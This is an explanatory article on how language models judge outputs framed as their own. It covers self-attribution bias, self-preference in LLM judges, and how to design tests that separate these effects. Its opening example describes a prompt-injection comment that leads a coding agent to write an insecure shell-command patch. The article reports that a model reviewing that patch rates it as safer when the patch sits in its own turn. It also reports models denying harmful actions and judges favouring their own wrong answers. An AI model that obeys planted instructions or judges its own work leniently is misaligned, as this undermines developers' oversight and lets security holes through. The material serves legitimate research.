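# Does perceived agency or ownership change how language models judge outcomes?

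## How a language model comes to judge its own work

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do a lot of checking as well as writing. A developer may ask one to grade an essay, rate the risk of an action, or approve a change to a program. Often the same model has just produced the work under review. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether a model judges identical work differently when it appears to have written the work, chosen it, or been responsible for the result. Their findings conflict. Some models excuse their own work, while others are harsher on it or show no difference. An *ownership framing* is anything in a prompt or transcript that presents the model as author, chooser, controller or responsible party.

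A coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit software, might receive a bug report and the files it needs to fix the bug. One file contains a comment that appears to come from a maintainer and tells contributors to pass user input straight to the system's command shell. An attacker planted the comment, a technique called prompt injection. The agent fixes the bug but also follows the comment, so its patch opens a security hole. The developer wants to know whether the patch is safe to merge into the main program.

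The developer can ask in the next message of the same conversation, or copy the patch into a new conversation and ask there. The follow-up question takes less work and costs less, because the system can reuse computation it has already stored for the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested cases like this one and found that the way of asking could change the verdict. The patch is identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the text around it.

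### How authorship shows in a transcript

A chat model receives a conversation only as text supplied by software. Before each reply, the software joins the messages so far into one sequence and inserts markers that label each part by role. A *user turn* holds what the person, or a program acting in the person's place, sent, and an *assistant turn* holds the model's reply. Many formats add a system message containing the developer's standing instructions. The model reads the whole sequence and continues it after the marker that opens a new assistant turn. In training, it learned to produce the text of assistant turns, so its own words normally appear there.

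But the assistant label doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. A developer who controls the input can put any text into an assistant turn, including a patch written by a person or a different model. Researchers call this prefilling. The model has no log of who wrote what, so it can only infer the author from cues.

In a follow-up question, the patch's position shows whose work it is. By the conventions of the format, a patch in an earlier assistant turn counts as the model's own, even without a statement that the model wrote it. This is *implied authorship*. Khullar and colleagues used three arrangements. In the neutral one, the user provides the patch and introduces it as "a proposed code patch". In the second, the patch is in an assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating of "the above patch". In the third, the user asks the model in a single request to write a patch and rate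 it, so no new message comes between the patch and the rating.

A prompt can also state who produced the item, with a sentence such as "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this". This is *stated authorship*, and it may be false. It is also easy to include without noticing. For example, the request to write and rate a patch in one go mentions "your patch", so it combines stated authorship with the item's position in the conversation.

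Style is another cue, because a model may have recognisable habits of phrasing, layout or naming. A model also tends to assign high probability to text it generated, and a model acting as judge could favour such predictable text without recognising it as its own. Style remains as a cue even when a developer copies a patch into a new conversation and removes every mention of its origin.

The remaining cue is an assigned role. A prompt such as "You are the fund manager who approved this purchase" casts the model as the decision-maker. The decision is fictional and appears in no earlier turn, so the model's ownership of it comes only from the role.

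The cues can contradict one another. In some scenarios, Khullar and colleagues placed actions the tested model had not generated in the assistant's position, and they warn that a model may infer this. Models occasionally denied having taken the harmful action, and the researchers excluded those cases from the comparison. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that a model accepts an ownership framing.

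### Writing, choosing, controlling, owning

The phrase "your patch" can refer to several relationships, which don't always occur together. The agent in the example wrote its patch. If three agents each write a patch and a fourth picks the best, the fourth has chosen a patch without writing any of it. The writers and the chooser may all have little control over the outcome, since whether the site stays up can depend on traffic, hardware and other teams' code. The person responsible for the release, who has to explain a failure, may be a manager who neither wrote nor picked the patch. Ownership in the sense of possession belongs with responsibility here, because in both cases the work or its result is somebody's, regardless of how it became theirs.

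A person can have one of these relations to an outcome without having the others. A lottery player chooses a ticket but has no control over the draw. A new director becomes responsible on the first day for a failing project that someone else started.

Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, separated the effect of choosing an article from the effect of owning it. Women students at the University of Minnesota rated eight articles, including a toaster and a portable radio. Most then chose one of two articles as payment, while one group received an article as a gift, and the students rated the articles again. Among students who had chosen between two closely matched articles and then read a short report on each, the rating of the chosen article rose by 0.38 on an eight-point scale and that of the rejected one fell by 0.41. These figures are corrected for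 the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the average. Students who received a gift did not change their rating of it.

Brehm was testing Festinger's then-recent theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable after making a choice because they know the rejected option had advantages. The discomfort is greater when the options were close in appeal. People reduce it by thinking better of the option they chose and worse of the one they rejected.

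### The findings on people

Experiments on language models draw freely on this literature and several related ones, so it helps to know what the original studies did. Some of those studies have not held up well.

Langer (1975) coined the term *illusion of control* for people's tendency to overestimate their influence on chance outcomes. In one study, office workers bought tickets for a small lottery. Half chose their own ticket, and the experimenter handed the others theirs. When later asked how much they would sell their ticket for, the choosers wanted more than $8 on average and the others about $2. But the choosers may have wanted more money without believing they were likelier to win. The tickets carried pictures of football players, so they may have liked theirs better, or they may have feared they would regret selling a winning ticket. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) make this objection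 in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* and support it with 17 experiments on 10,825 people. In the first, choosers rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale and non-choosers at 5.45. Across the experiments, choosers rarely felt likelier to win than non-choosers, and when they did, the difference came from beliefs people already held. For example, someone who thinks the middle ticket is lucky will choose it if they can, and will then rate its chances highly.

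In research on language models, *choice-supportive bias* means greater confidence in an option because the model has already chosen it, whereas the human finding concerns memory. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, had students choose between two job candidates, blind dates or roommates, and later asked them which option each feature had belonged to. The students attributed more of the good features to the option they had picked, and in some scenarios they did the same with good features that neither option had. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, told people they had chosen an option they had actually rejected, and found that people then remembered that option more favourably. This is the nearest human counterpart to falsely telling a model that it wrote something. Henkel and Mather add that earlier studies found no such bias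 when someone else had made the choice at random.

Ownership does matter when a price is involved. In 1980 Thaler coined the term *endowment effect* for the extra value people place on a good once they own it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 and let the students trade. The median seller asked more than twice what the median buyer would pay, and only a fifth of the expected trades took place. Tokens redeemable for a fixed sum traded as theory predicts, so confusion about the rules cannot be the reason. Whether ownership makes a difference can depend on what the owner is asked. Brehm asked people to rate a gift, and they did not come to like it better. The mug owners had to consider giving something up, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

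*Escalation of commitment* concerns decisions for which people are responsible. Staw (1976) asked business students to play an executive who allocates research money between company divisions. After learning that the first allocation had gone badly, students who had made it themselves gave the failing division more in the next round than students who had inherited it from someone else. The finding has a poor replication record. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the entry for Staw's study in an open atlas of replications, lists two attempts, one with mixed results and one that failed.

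In 1971, Jones and Nisbett proposed the *actor-observer asymmetry*, the idea that people explain their own behaviour by their situation and other people's behaviour by their character. For example, a driver who arrives late blames the traffic, while the friend who was waiting thinks the driver was careless. Malle pooled the published studies in 2006 and found an average effect of zero after correcting for publication bias. The asymmetry held for bad events but reversed for good ones.

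The term *self-attribution bias* has two meanings. Khullar and colleagues use it for a model's tendency to rate the same item as safer or more correct when it appears to be the model's own. Psychologists have long used it for the habit of crediting success to skill and blaming failure on luck. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, demonstrated that habit with a game in which players hit cartoon moles on a touchscreen. The feedback depended on the players' aim in some stretches and was random in others, and the players had to say which. They were more likely to answer "skill" after good feedback than after bad. A model could have this bias in explaining results and still rate its own patches fairly.

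### Why a similar pattern need not have a similar cause

If a model rates an option more highly after choosing it, calling this dissonance would be premature. The model may have preferred the option from the start, like the believer in lucky middle tickets, in which case the choice revealed the preference without changing it. Klusowski and colleagues had to separate these explanations in people, after textbooks had treated the illusion of control as settled for decades, and separating them is no easier in a language model.

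Some explanations of the human effect also apply poorly to language models. Mather and colleagues traced much of their effect to the moment of recall, when people half remember a feature and guess which option it belonged to. A model can reread both options if they are still in its transcript. Other explanations are specific to models. Because a language model continues text, it may favour continuations that agree with the preceding text. Its training data include many authors who defend their work, and later training may reward it for maintaining a consistent character. Khullar and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to human commitment but leave the mechanism to future research.

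The remedy for a model's leniency depends on its cause. Mather and colleagues cite an experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) in which people became less overconfident about their answers once they had to give arguments against them. If a model is lenient because of where a patch appears in the transcript, that exercise might not help at all, while moving the patch to a new conversation might help a lot.

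### Sycophancy and its loose extension

*Sycophancy* means shifting a judgement towards what someone else appears to want or believe. For example, a model is being sycophantic if it objects to a patch, the user replies "I'm fairly sure it's fine", and the model withdraws the objection without having learned anything new about the code.

Some researchers also use "sycophancy" for a model's leniency towards its own earlier output. Khullar and colleagues write of "self-sycophancy" when a model picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and then raises its rating of that answer more than its ratings of the others. This use of the word is loose, because an earlier answer is not a person the model can flatter. The two tendencies can also have opposite effects. If a user disputes something the model said earlier, sycophancy makes the model more likely to retract it, while attachment to its earlier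 answer makes it more likely to stand by it. A model could therefore be very sycophantic without being attached to its own answers.

Favoring its own work and telling users what they want to hear can look alike in a model. A developer who asks "is your patch ready to merge?" probably hopes to hear yes. If the model approves, it may be judging its own work leniently, or it may be giving the answer the developer seemed to want, as it might have done for anyone's patch.

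## Designing a test for ownership effects

One developer might ask a model "is your patch ready to merge?" while another asks about a stranger's patch in a new conversation. If the verdicts differ, the reason could be the patches themselves, their places in the transcript, the word "your", or perhaps the answer each developer seems to hope for. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can first hold the item constant, then change one cue at a time, compare the model's own items with someone else's, check the verdicts against the truth where it is known, and finally repeat everything with other wordings and other models.

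### One item, one cue

The item has to be the same text in every condition. If the item is a patch the model wrote, this means saving the patch and pasting that copy into each version of the conversation. If the model wrote a new patch each time, a higher rating could reflect a better patch.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) made the conditions differ by a single token, the smallest unit of text that a model reads. Armstrong asked the model a question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then a related one, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the model's turn, Yes in one conversation and No in the other, so any difference in the second answer must come from that word. Because the model never generated the first answer, the comparison measures the effect of placing an answer in the model's turn, but not any effect that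 generating it would add.

A model can also miss the ownership cue. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues put the same message in an assistant turn, a user turn or a system message and asked models who had written it. Only 7 of 25 models recognised the assistant-turn message as their own. If one of the other 18 showed no ownership effect, it might be impartial, or it might have missed the cue. Asking the model who wrote the item helps distinguish these explanations, provided the question is asked in a separate copy of the conversation so that it can't draw attention to authorship before the rating. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the cue had no effect, because six of the 18 models had internal activity that distinguished assistant-turn messages even though their answers didn't.

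Any edit to a prompt changes a model's output a little, so Li and colleagues also ran a control in which they left the message in the user turn and changed one ordinary word in the sentence before it. In the models that recognised their own messages, this typically shifted the next-word prediction only 8% as much as moving the message from the user turn to the assistant turn did. In the models with neither recognition nor the internal difference, the figure was 81%, so switching the apparent author had little more effect than changing a word.

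A judge may also show no ownership effect because it largely ignores what it is supposed to judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested for this by reversing the scoring criteria for answers to health questions while leaving the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed every verdict, but the verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. The reversed criteria may be partly responsible, since a small model wrote them, although the researchers reviewed them. Still, if a judge's verdicts barely change when its instructions are reversed, the lack of an ownership effect is weak evidence that ownership doesn't matter.

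### Crossing the author with the position

A model might rate anything in an assistant turn higher, so holding the item constant isn't enough to show that it treats its own work specially. Khullar and colleagues therefore independently varied who generated the item and whether the format presents it as the model's own. An *own-output test* uses items that the judging model generated, and a *fixed-item test* uses items from another model or from people. The crossed design presents both kinds of item in both formats.

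Here is an invented example. An email assistant rates the risk of actions such as forwarding a contract to an outside address, from 0 for harmless to 10 for very dangerous. The mean ratings are:

| Who generated the action | Shown in a user turn | Shown in an assistant turn | Drop in rated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant itself | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Another model | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The assistant rates its own actions 3 points safer when they appear in its own turn than in the user's turn. It rates another model's actions 1 point safer there, so position alone accounts for 1 point. The other 2 points appear only when the assistant generated the action: (7 − 4) − (7 − 6) = 2. Both models' actions score 7 in the user's turn, so in a neutral format the assistant shows no *self-preference*, the tendency of a judge to favour its own outputs over those of others.

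Which figure matters depends on the purpose. For a developer choosing between a follow-up question and a new conversation, the full 3 points are relevant because the assistant would be reviewing its own actions. For a researcher studying whether generation matters, the relevant figure is 2 points. Someone who ran only a fixed-item test would find 1 point and might conclude that the follow-up question is nearly harmless.

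The 2 points could still come from differences between the two sets of actions, since the assistant's may happen to be borderline cases whose ratings move easily. To check this, the other model can judge both sets as well. If the items are the cause, ratings of the assistant's actions will shift more under either judge. If generation is the cause, each judge's ratings will shift more for the actions it generated. Khullar and colleagues did this on a larger scale, with a grid in which models rated one another's patches.

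The subtraction also protects against accidental differences in wording. If the user-turn prompt happens to sound stricter than the assistant-turn prompt, that should affect both rows of the table, and subtracting one row from the other removes the effect if it is about the same size in both.

### What to measure, and against what

The *mean shift* in the table is the average change in rating when the same items move from one format to the other. It can be zero even when every rating changes, for example if half the items rise by 3 points and half fall by 3.

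The *rate of reversed verdicts* is the share of items whose verdict changes, for example from "block" to "approve". The experimenter should count the two directions separately, because leniency shifts verdicts in one direction, while noise shifts them in both. The rate also needs a baseline, because a judge may contradict itself when given the identical prompt twice. To account for this, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) sent each item to the judge four times, twice under each of two wordings, and subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across wordings.

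The results from Bellibatlu and colleagues show that subtracting agreement after rewording from agreement on a repeated prompt can make an erratic judge look stable. When Llama 3 8B rated how well summaries hold together, its ratings always matched on a repeated prompt, but only 66.8% of the time after rewording. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings matched 63.0% of the time on a repeated prompt and 62.8% after rewording. DeepSeek's ratings were already so inconsistent that rewording could not reduce agreement much further, so the 0.2-point difference is not evidence of stability. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results where agreement on the repeated prompt is below 90%, and the same rule would suit ownership tests.

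Neither measure shows which rating is right. In the invented example, if the true risk were 4, the assistant would have been too harsh in the user turn. For code, an experimenter can run the project's tests to see whether a patch passes, as Khullar and colleagues did. There is often no such check for the risk of an action, and they relied on their own estimates for a set of computer-use scenarios.

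With ground truth, the experimenter can compute the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked good item gets a higher rating than a randomly picked bad one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose two good patches get correctness ratings of 6 and 8, and two bad ones get 3 and 5. The good patch has the higher rating in all four good-bad pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

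If the model adds 1 point to every score, the good patches get 7 and 9, the bad ones get 4 and 6, and the AUROC is still 1 because the order hasn't changed. If the model instead adds 2 points to the bad patches only, they get 5 and 7, while the good ones stay at 6 and 8. One good patch now scores below one bad patch, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

A uniform shift can still cause mistakes. A developer who merges every patch rated 6 or higher would merge no bad patches under the original ratings, but would merge one after every rating rises by a point. Raising the threshold to 7 would fix this. No threshold fixes the second case, because any threshold that admits both good patches also admits a bad one. Khullar and colleagues' coding results are closer to the second case, with more inflation for failing patches than for passing ones.

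### When an earlier answer is evidence

A model that shifts its judgment toward an earlier one is not always making a mistake. If the evidence behind the earlier judgment is no longer available, that judgment is the best evidence the model has. The earlier judgment is uninformative only when the model still has all of that evidence and could reach the same result by reassessing it.

The same holds for a model. If the email assistant can still see everything it saw when it forwarded the contract, it learns nothing more about the risk from having forwarded it. But suppose the assistant had first looked up the address and found that it belonged to the company's auditor, and the software later removed that lookup from the transcript. The decision to forward would then be the only remaining evidence of the lookup, so a lower risk rating would be reasonable. This matters in practice because many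 current models reason at length before they answer, and Khullar and colleagues' test items did not include the reasoning that had produced them.

How much weight the earlier answer deserves depends on the evidence for it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) defines a belief's weight, for an ideal observer, as the amount of evidence behind it. The models in its experiments kept an answer but not the evidence, and worked out the weight again from whatever text they could reread. Without that text, a model may be unable to tell a carefully checked answer from a guess.

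Even when a model has all the evidence in view, its earlier answer could help a little, because its reasoning varies from one attempt to the next and two attempts are often better than one. However, an answer from a separate run of the same model, given the same information, should help equally. An experimenter can therefore present the same answer as the model's own in one condition and as a separate run's in the other. Any extra weight the model gives the answer when it is presented as its own is an ownership effect.

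Another approach is to remove the model's earlier answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares replies written with the full conversation to replies written after a placeholder has replaced each of the model's previous answers. If the replies are just as good without those answers, the model had little reason to defer to them. Ground truth also helps, because justified deference should make verdicts more accurate. If AUROC falls instead, missing evidence does little to justify the leniency.

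### Models that know the experiment

Many ownership tests adapt famous experiments on people, and the models' training data includes descriptions of those experiments and their results. A model might therefore produce the expected result because it has learned from them how subjects are supposed to respond.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this by running classic experiments in two versions, one with the experiment's name in the prompt and one presented as a routine task. Each version used either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. In Asch's conformity experiment, for example, people hear several others give the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line, and roughly a third go along with it. Bose's model read the wrong answers in a shared transcript, and the invented version replaced the lines with strings of symbols.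 The results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were:

| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share going along with the group) | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Framing (extra preference for a sure option when the prompt describes gains rather than losses) | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
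| Anchoring (pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost (extra willingness to continue after money has been spent) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Naming the experiment in the prompt raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity from 0% to 83.3%. In some of the conforming replies, the model stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer instead. If Bose had run only the named version, the model would have looked far more conformist than people are. Two Llama models conformed at most 1% of the time, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

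The name didn't produce every effect. Anchoring depended on whether the model already knew the answer. When the quantity was invented, the anchor was the only information available, so using it may have been sensible. Sunk cost, the closest of the four to an ownership effect, never appeared, but the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the effect unlikely. Bose ran every test except conformity on this model alone.

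The study also does not show that models identify experiments unaided, because Bose supplied the experiment's name. Models might treat "Asch conformity experiment" as an instruction to conform. Giving them the wrong name would help test whether they do, but Bose has not yet tried this.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, found that whether a model recognizes an experiment doesn't always predict whether its answers match the human results. They gave models a well-known vignette by Knobe, in which people tend to call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional. DeepSeek V3.2 could name the source in every run and gpt-oss-120B in only 5% of runs, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. In a trust game with money, both usually identified the source, but neither behaved like the human players. Rewriting the material or removing names lowered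 the match with human results by at most 5.2 percentage points. That check covered only two studies and four models, so it doesn't rule out imitation in the rest of the literature, but it does mean that a model's familiarity with an experiment doesn't prove that it is imitating the published result.

The cautious way to test for ownership effects is to write new material and leave psychological terms out of the prompt. If the effect appears only with the textbook version of an experiment, or only when the prompt names the effect, the result reflects what the model read about it in training.

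### Small changes of wording

In *JudgeSense*, rewording an instruction reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, beyond their disagreement on repeated prompts. It reduced agreement by only 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Much of this gap comes from the five-point scale, where a rating has more nearby values to shift to. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into two, the effect of rewording shrank by 58.6%. Most ownership tests use an even finer rating scale.

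Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five wordings of each judging prompt across five models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the judges' agreement was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.40 or lower across wordings, depending on how the researchers averaged. Human raters' agreement fell by only about 0.1 when their instructions changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that switching between two equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict from repeated trials in 5 of 20 cases.

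An ownership effect of half a point could easily come from phrasing. A test can guard against this by using several versions of the question in all four cells of the crossed design and calculating the shift separately for each version. If the 2 points in the invented example came from only one of five versions, that version's wording would be a more likely cause than ownership. Khullar and colleagues tried three wordings of their neutral prompt and saw only minor changes.

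The surrounding instructions need the same treatment. In one small Qwen model, Armstrong changed only the system prompt, from answering as a survey respondent to answering as a helpful assistant. The share of question pairs in which a first Yes made a second Yes more likely rose from 12% to 81%. Role descriptions can also largely determine the answers. In another of Bose's experiments, which tested whether models return favours, a model described as warm and cooperative granted every request and one described as sceptical and independent-minded granted almost none, whether or not it had received a favour first. Describing a model as "the proud founder of the project" would therefore test the effect of the word "proud" at least as much as the effect of having founded the project.

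### Results that expire

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, ran their experiments twice. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight favoured the human, by 5 to 31 points on average. The gap grew when the researchers called the algorithm an "LLM agent" and shrank when they called it an "expert algorithm".

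In January 2026 they repeated the experiment with six newer models from the same developers. The average gap had almost disappeared, and all six models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would explain.

The results of a second experiment changed even more between 2024 and 2026. The models saw ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, then had to bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. In 2024, many models bet on the algorithm even when it was the worse predictor. The researchers estimate that when the human was the better predictor, a smaller model chose correctly about a third of the time in 2024 and more than 90% of the time in 2026. Some preference for the algorithm may remain, but the evidence for it is now borderline.

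These experiments concern trust in others, but stated authorship also labels a source, so there is no reason to expect its effects to last longer. A report of an ownership result should therefore give the exact model version and a date. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so testing several of them adds less evidence than testing the same number of unrelated models. The 25 judges in *JudgeSense* came from eight developers. The harm from rewording passed Bellibatlu and colleagues' threshold for a meaningful effect on all four tasks when they treated the judges as independent, but on only two when they grouped the judges by developer.

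Rerunning an old test requires the original model, which the developer may have withdrawn. Bo and colleagues had to use a different Claude model in one of their follow-up checks for this reason. If experimenters save the items, the prompts and every raw answer, later researchers can at least compare new results with the old ones.

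## Testing whether a model prefers its own outputs

Most of the evidence on models judging their own work comes from a simpler test than the crossed design, one that measures self-preference. A model reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, or reads a single answer and scores it. Some of the answers are its own, but the model usually isn't told this, and all of them appear in the user turn, so there is no ownership framing.

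The judge has no record of writing any of the answers, so any favouritism has to come from the text. Researchers disagree about the cause. The judge may recognise its own writing, or it may favour text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. Its answers may also be better than the other models' answers.

### From self-enhancement to self-recognition

By 2023 developers were using GPT-4 to grade other chatbots because human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The paper also compared how often six models won under different judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

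Zheng and colleagues called this self-enhancement bias, a term from social psychology, but they did not claim to have shown it, because they had little data and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do. Later researchers have mostly looked for ways around this difficulty.

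Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether language models acting as judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They call a model's ability to tell its own outputs from those of people and other models *self-recognition*, without implying that the model has any notion of itself. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. The researchers then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. They asked each question twice, with the summaries in the opposite order the second time, and averaged the results to reduce the effect of order. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the order changed, and even GPT-4 did so 25% of the time.

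GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human-written ones but not from those of the two stronger models. Recognition seems to depend on the material. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which scored below 50%.

The summaries had no human ratings, so the test for bias used only the judges' scores. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. The two chances add up to 120%, so the judges can't both be right. The actual sums did exceed 100%. But this argument assumes a single standard of quality. A judge that rates short summaries highest will probably write short ones, so two judges with different standards could each rate their own summaries higher even if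 authorship had no effect on their scores.

The main experiment changed the models' ability to recognise their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means training them further on a small set of examples, to say which of two summaries they had written. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This relationship was roughly linear and held on the dataset the model had not trained on. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, so the fine-tuned models had not become better writers. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference.

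The result is suggestive, but the training and test questions are very similar. In both, the model sees two summaries and answers "1" or "2". A model trained to give the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. Such carry-over would also explain why recognition and preference scores move together in the other models, since one trained to pick the longer summary might pick it whatever the question. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial, and wrote in 2024 that confirming the cause would take tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist.

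They also ran a small experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of ownership. They told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the names swapped. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary was labeled as theirs. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for either model on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on both.

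### The familiarity account

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text that is familiar to them, and they measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The perplexity of a text is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product). If the model gave each of three tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gave the third token only 0.05, the perplexity is about 4.3.

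A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because the model generates it by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, and it assigns them high probability again when it later processes the text. Text from another model can be just as predictable, especially if the two models were trained on similar data.

Wataoka and colleagues first measured how strong self-preference was. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for one of two answers from anonymous models. When voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When they preferred the opponent's answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 cases, or 42.5%. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges, and three of the others had slightly negative differences. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained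 that it couldn't see physical objects before giving its list, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own.

By the same counts, voters chose GPT-4's answer in about seven cases out of eight. Where it lost, the two answers may often have been close in quality or the vote a matter of taste, as with the blue items, and even an impartial judge would disagree with such votes more often. So some of the 0.52 probably reflects how good GPT-4 was. The measure would also push a model that usually loses towards a negative score.

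To test the familiarity account, Wataoka and colleagues needed the judges' token probabilities, which OpenAI did not make available for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they used the six open models. They calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair, grouped pairs with similar differences, and computed how often the judge chose the first answer in each group. Five of the six judges clearly favoured the more predictable answer, and four of them did so more strongly than the human voters. The researchers then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that didn't. For four of the six judges, win rates were about the same in both sets when the difference in perplexity was the same, so the judge's own answers did about as well as equally predictable answers from other models.

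Self-preference may be a side effect of a general preference for predictable text, regardless of who wrote it. The evidence has a large gap because GPT-4, which had by far the strongest bias, could not be included in the perplexity analysis. Wataoka and colleagues later found that newer Llama models also relied on perplexity more than people do. But those models had written none of the answers, so the result doesn't show how they would judge their own.

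### Preferring a better answer

A judge that picks its own answer because it is correct is not biased. Researchers still publish raw comparisons, which can't be used to distinguish this from bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), for example, reports that judges able to handle images tended to give their own answers higher average scores, which would also happen if those answers were better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested self-preference on tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong, using 500 mathematics problems, multiple-choice factual questions, and short programs checked by tests. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, without seeing which model had written which answer. Models that were better at a task preferred their own answers more often,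 with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three task types. They were also more accurate judges.

Chen and colleagues then looked only at pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. They call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer is right and harmful if it is wrong. When the two strongest judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, picked their own answers to mathematics problems, those answers were right 97% and 95% of the time. On the other two tasks, they were right between 81% and 89% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B had the wrong answer and its opponent had the right one, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on questions of fact.

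These figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is the right one in 95 of 100 pairs. If the judge picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, 95 of its 99 votes for itself, or 96%, are correct. But it has also chosen its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer was wrong. This may be acceptable to someone comparing average scores across models, but not to someone who relies on a model to catch its own mistakes, because all the mistakes are in those five cases.

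Even harmful self-preference may not be favouritism. A model that made an algebra error may repeat it when checking the answer, and would then approve the same wrong answer from any model. Researchers can test for this by measuring how often the judge accepts other models' wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty with hard questions. On mathematics problems where the judges reasoned first, correcting for this lowered measured self-preference from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3.3-70B it fell from 29.4% to 4.4%, which was no longer statistically significant. Some judges therefore do seem to favour their own answers, but much less than the uncorrected figures suggest.

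Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned step by step before their verdict, and fell further with versions of the models that had learned to reason at length. This is what we would expect if the judges were failing to spot errors, since thinking harder should help them find more. Many current models reason at length by default, so rates from judges that answered immediately probably overstate harmful self-preference in these models.

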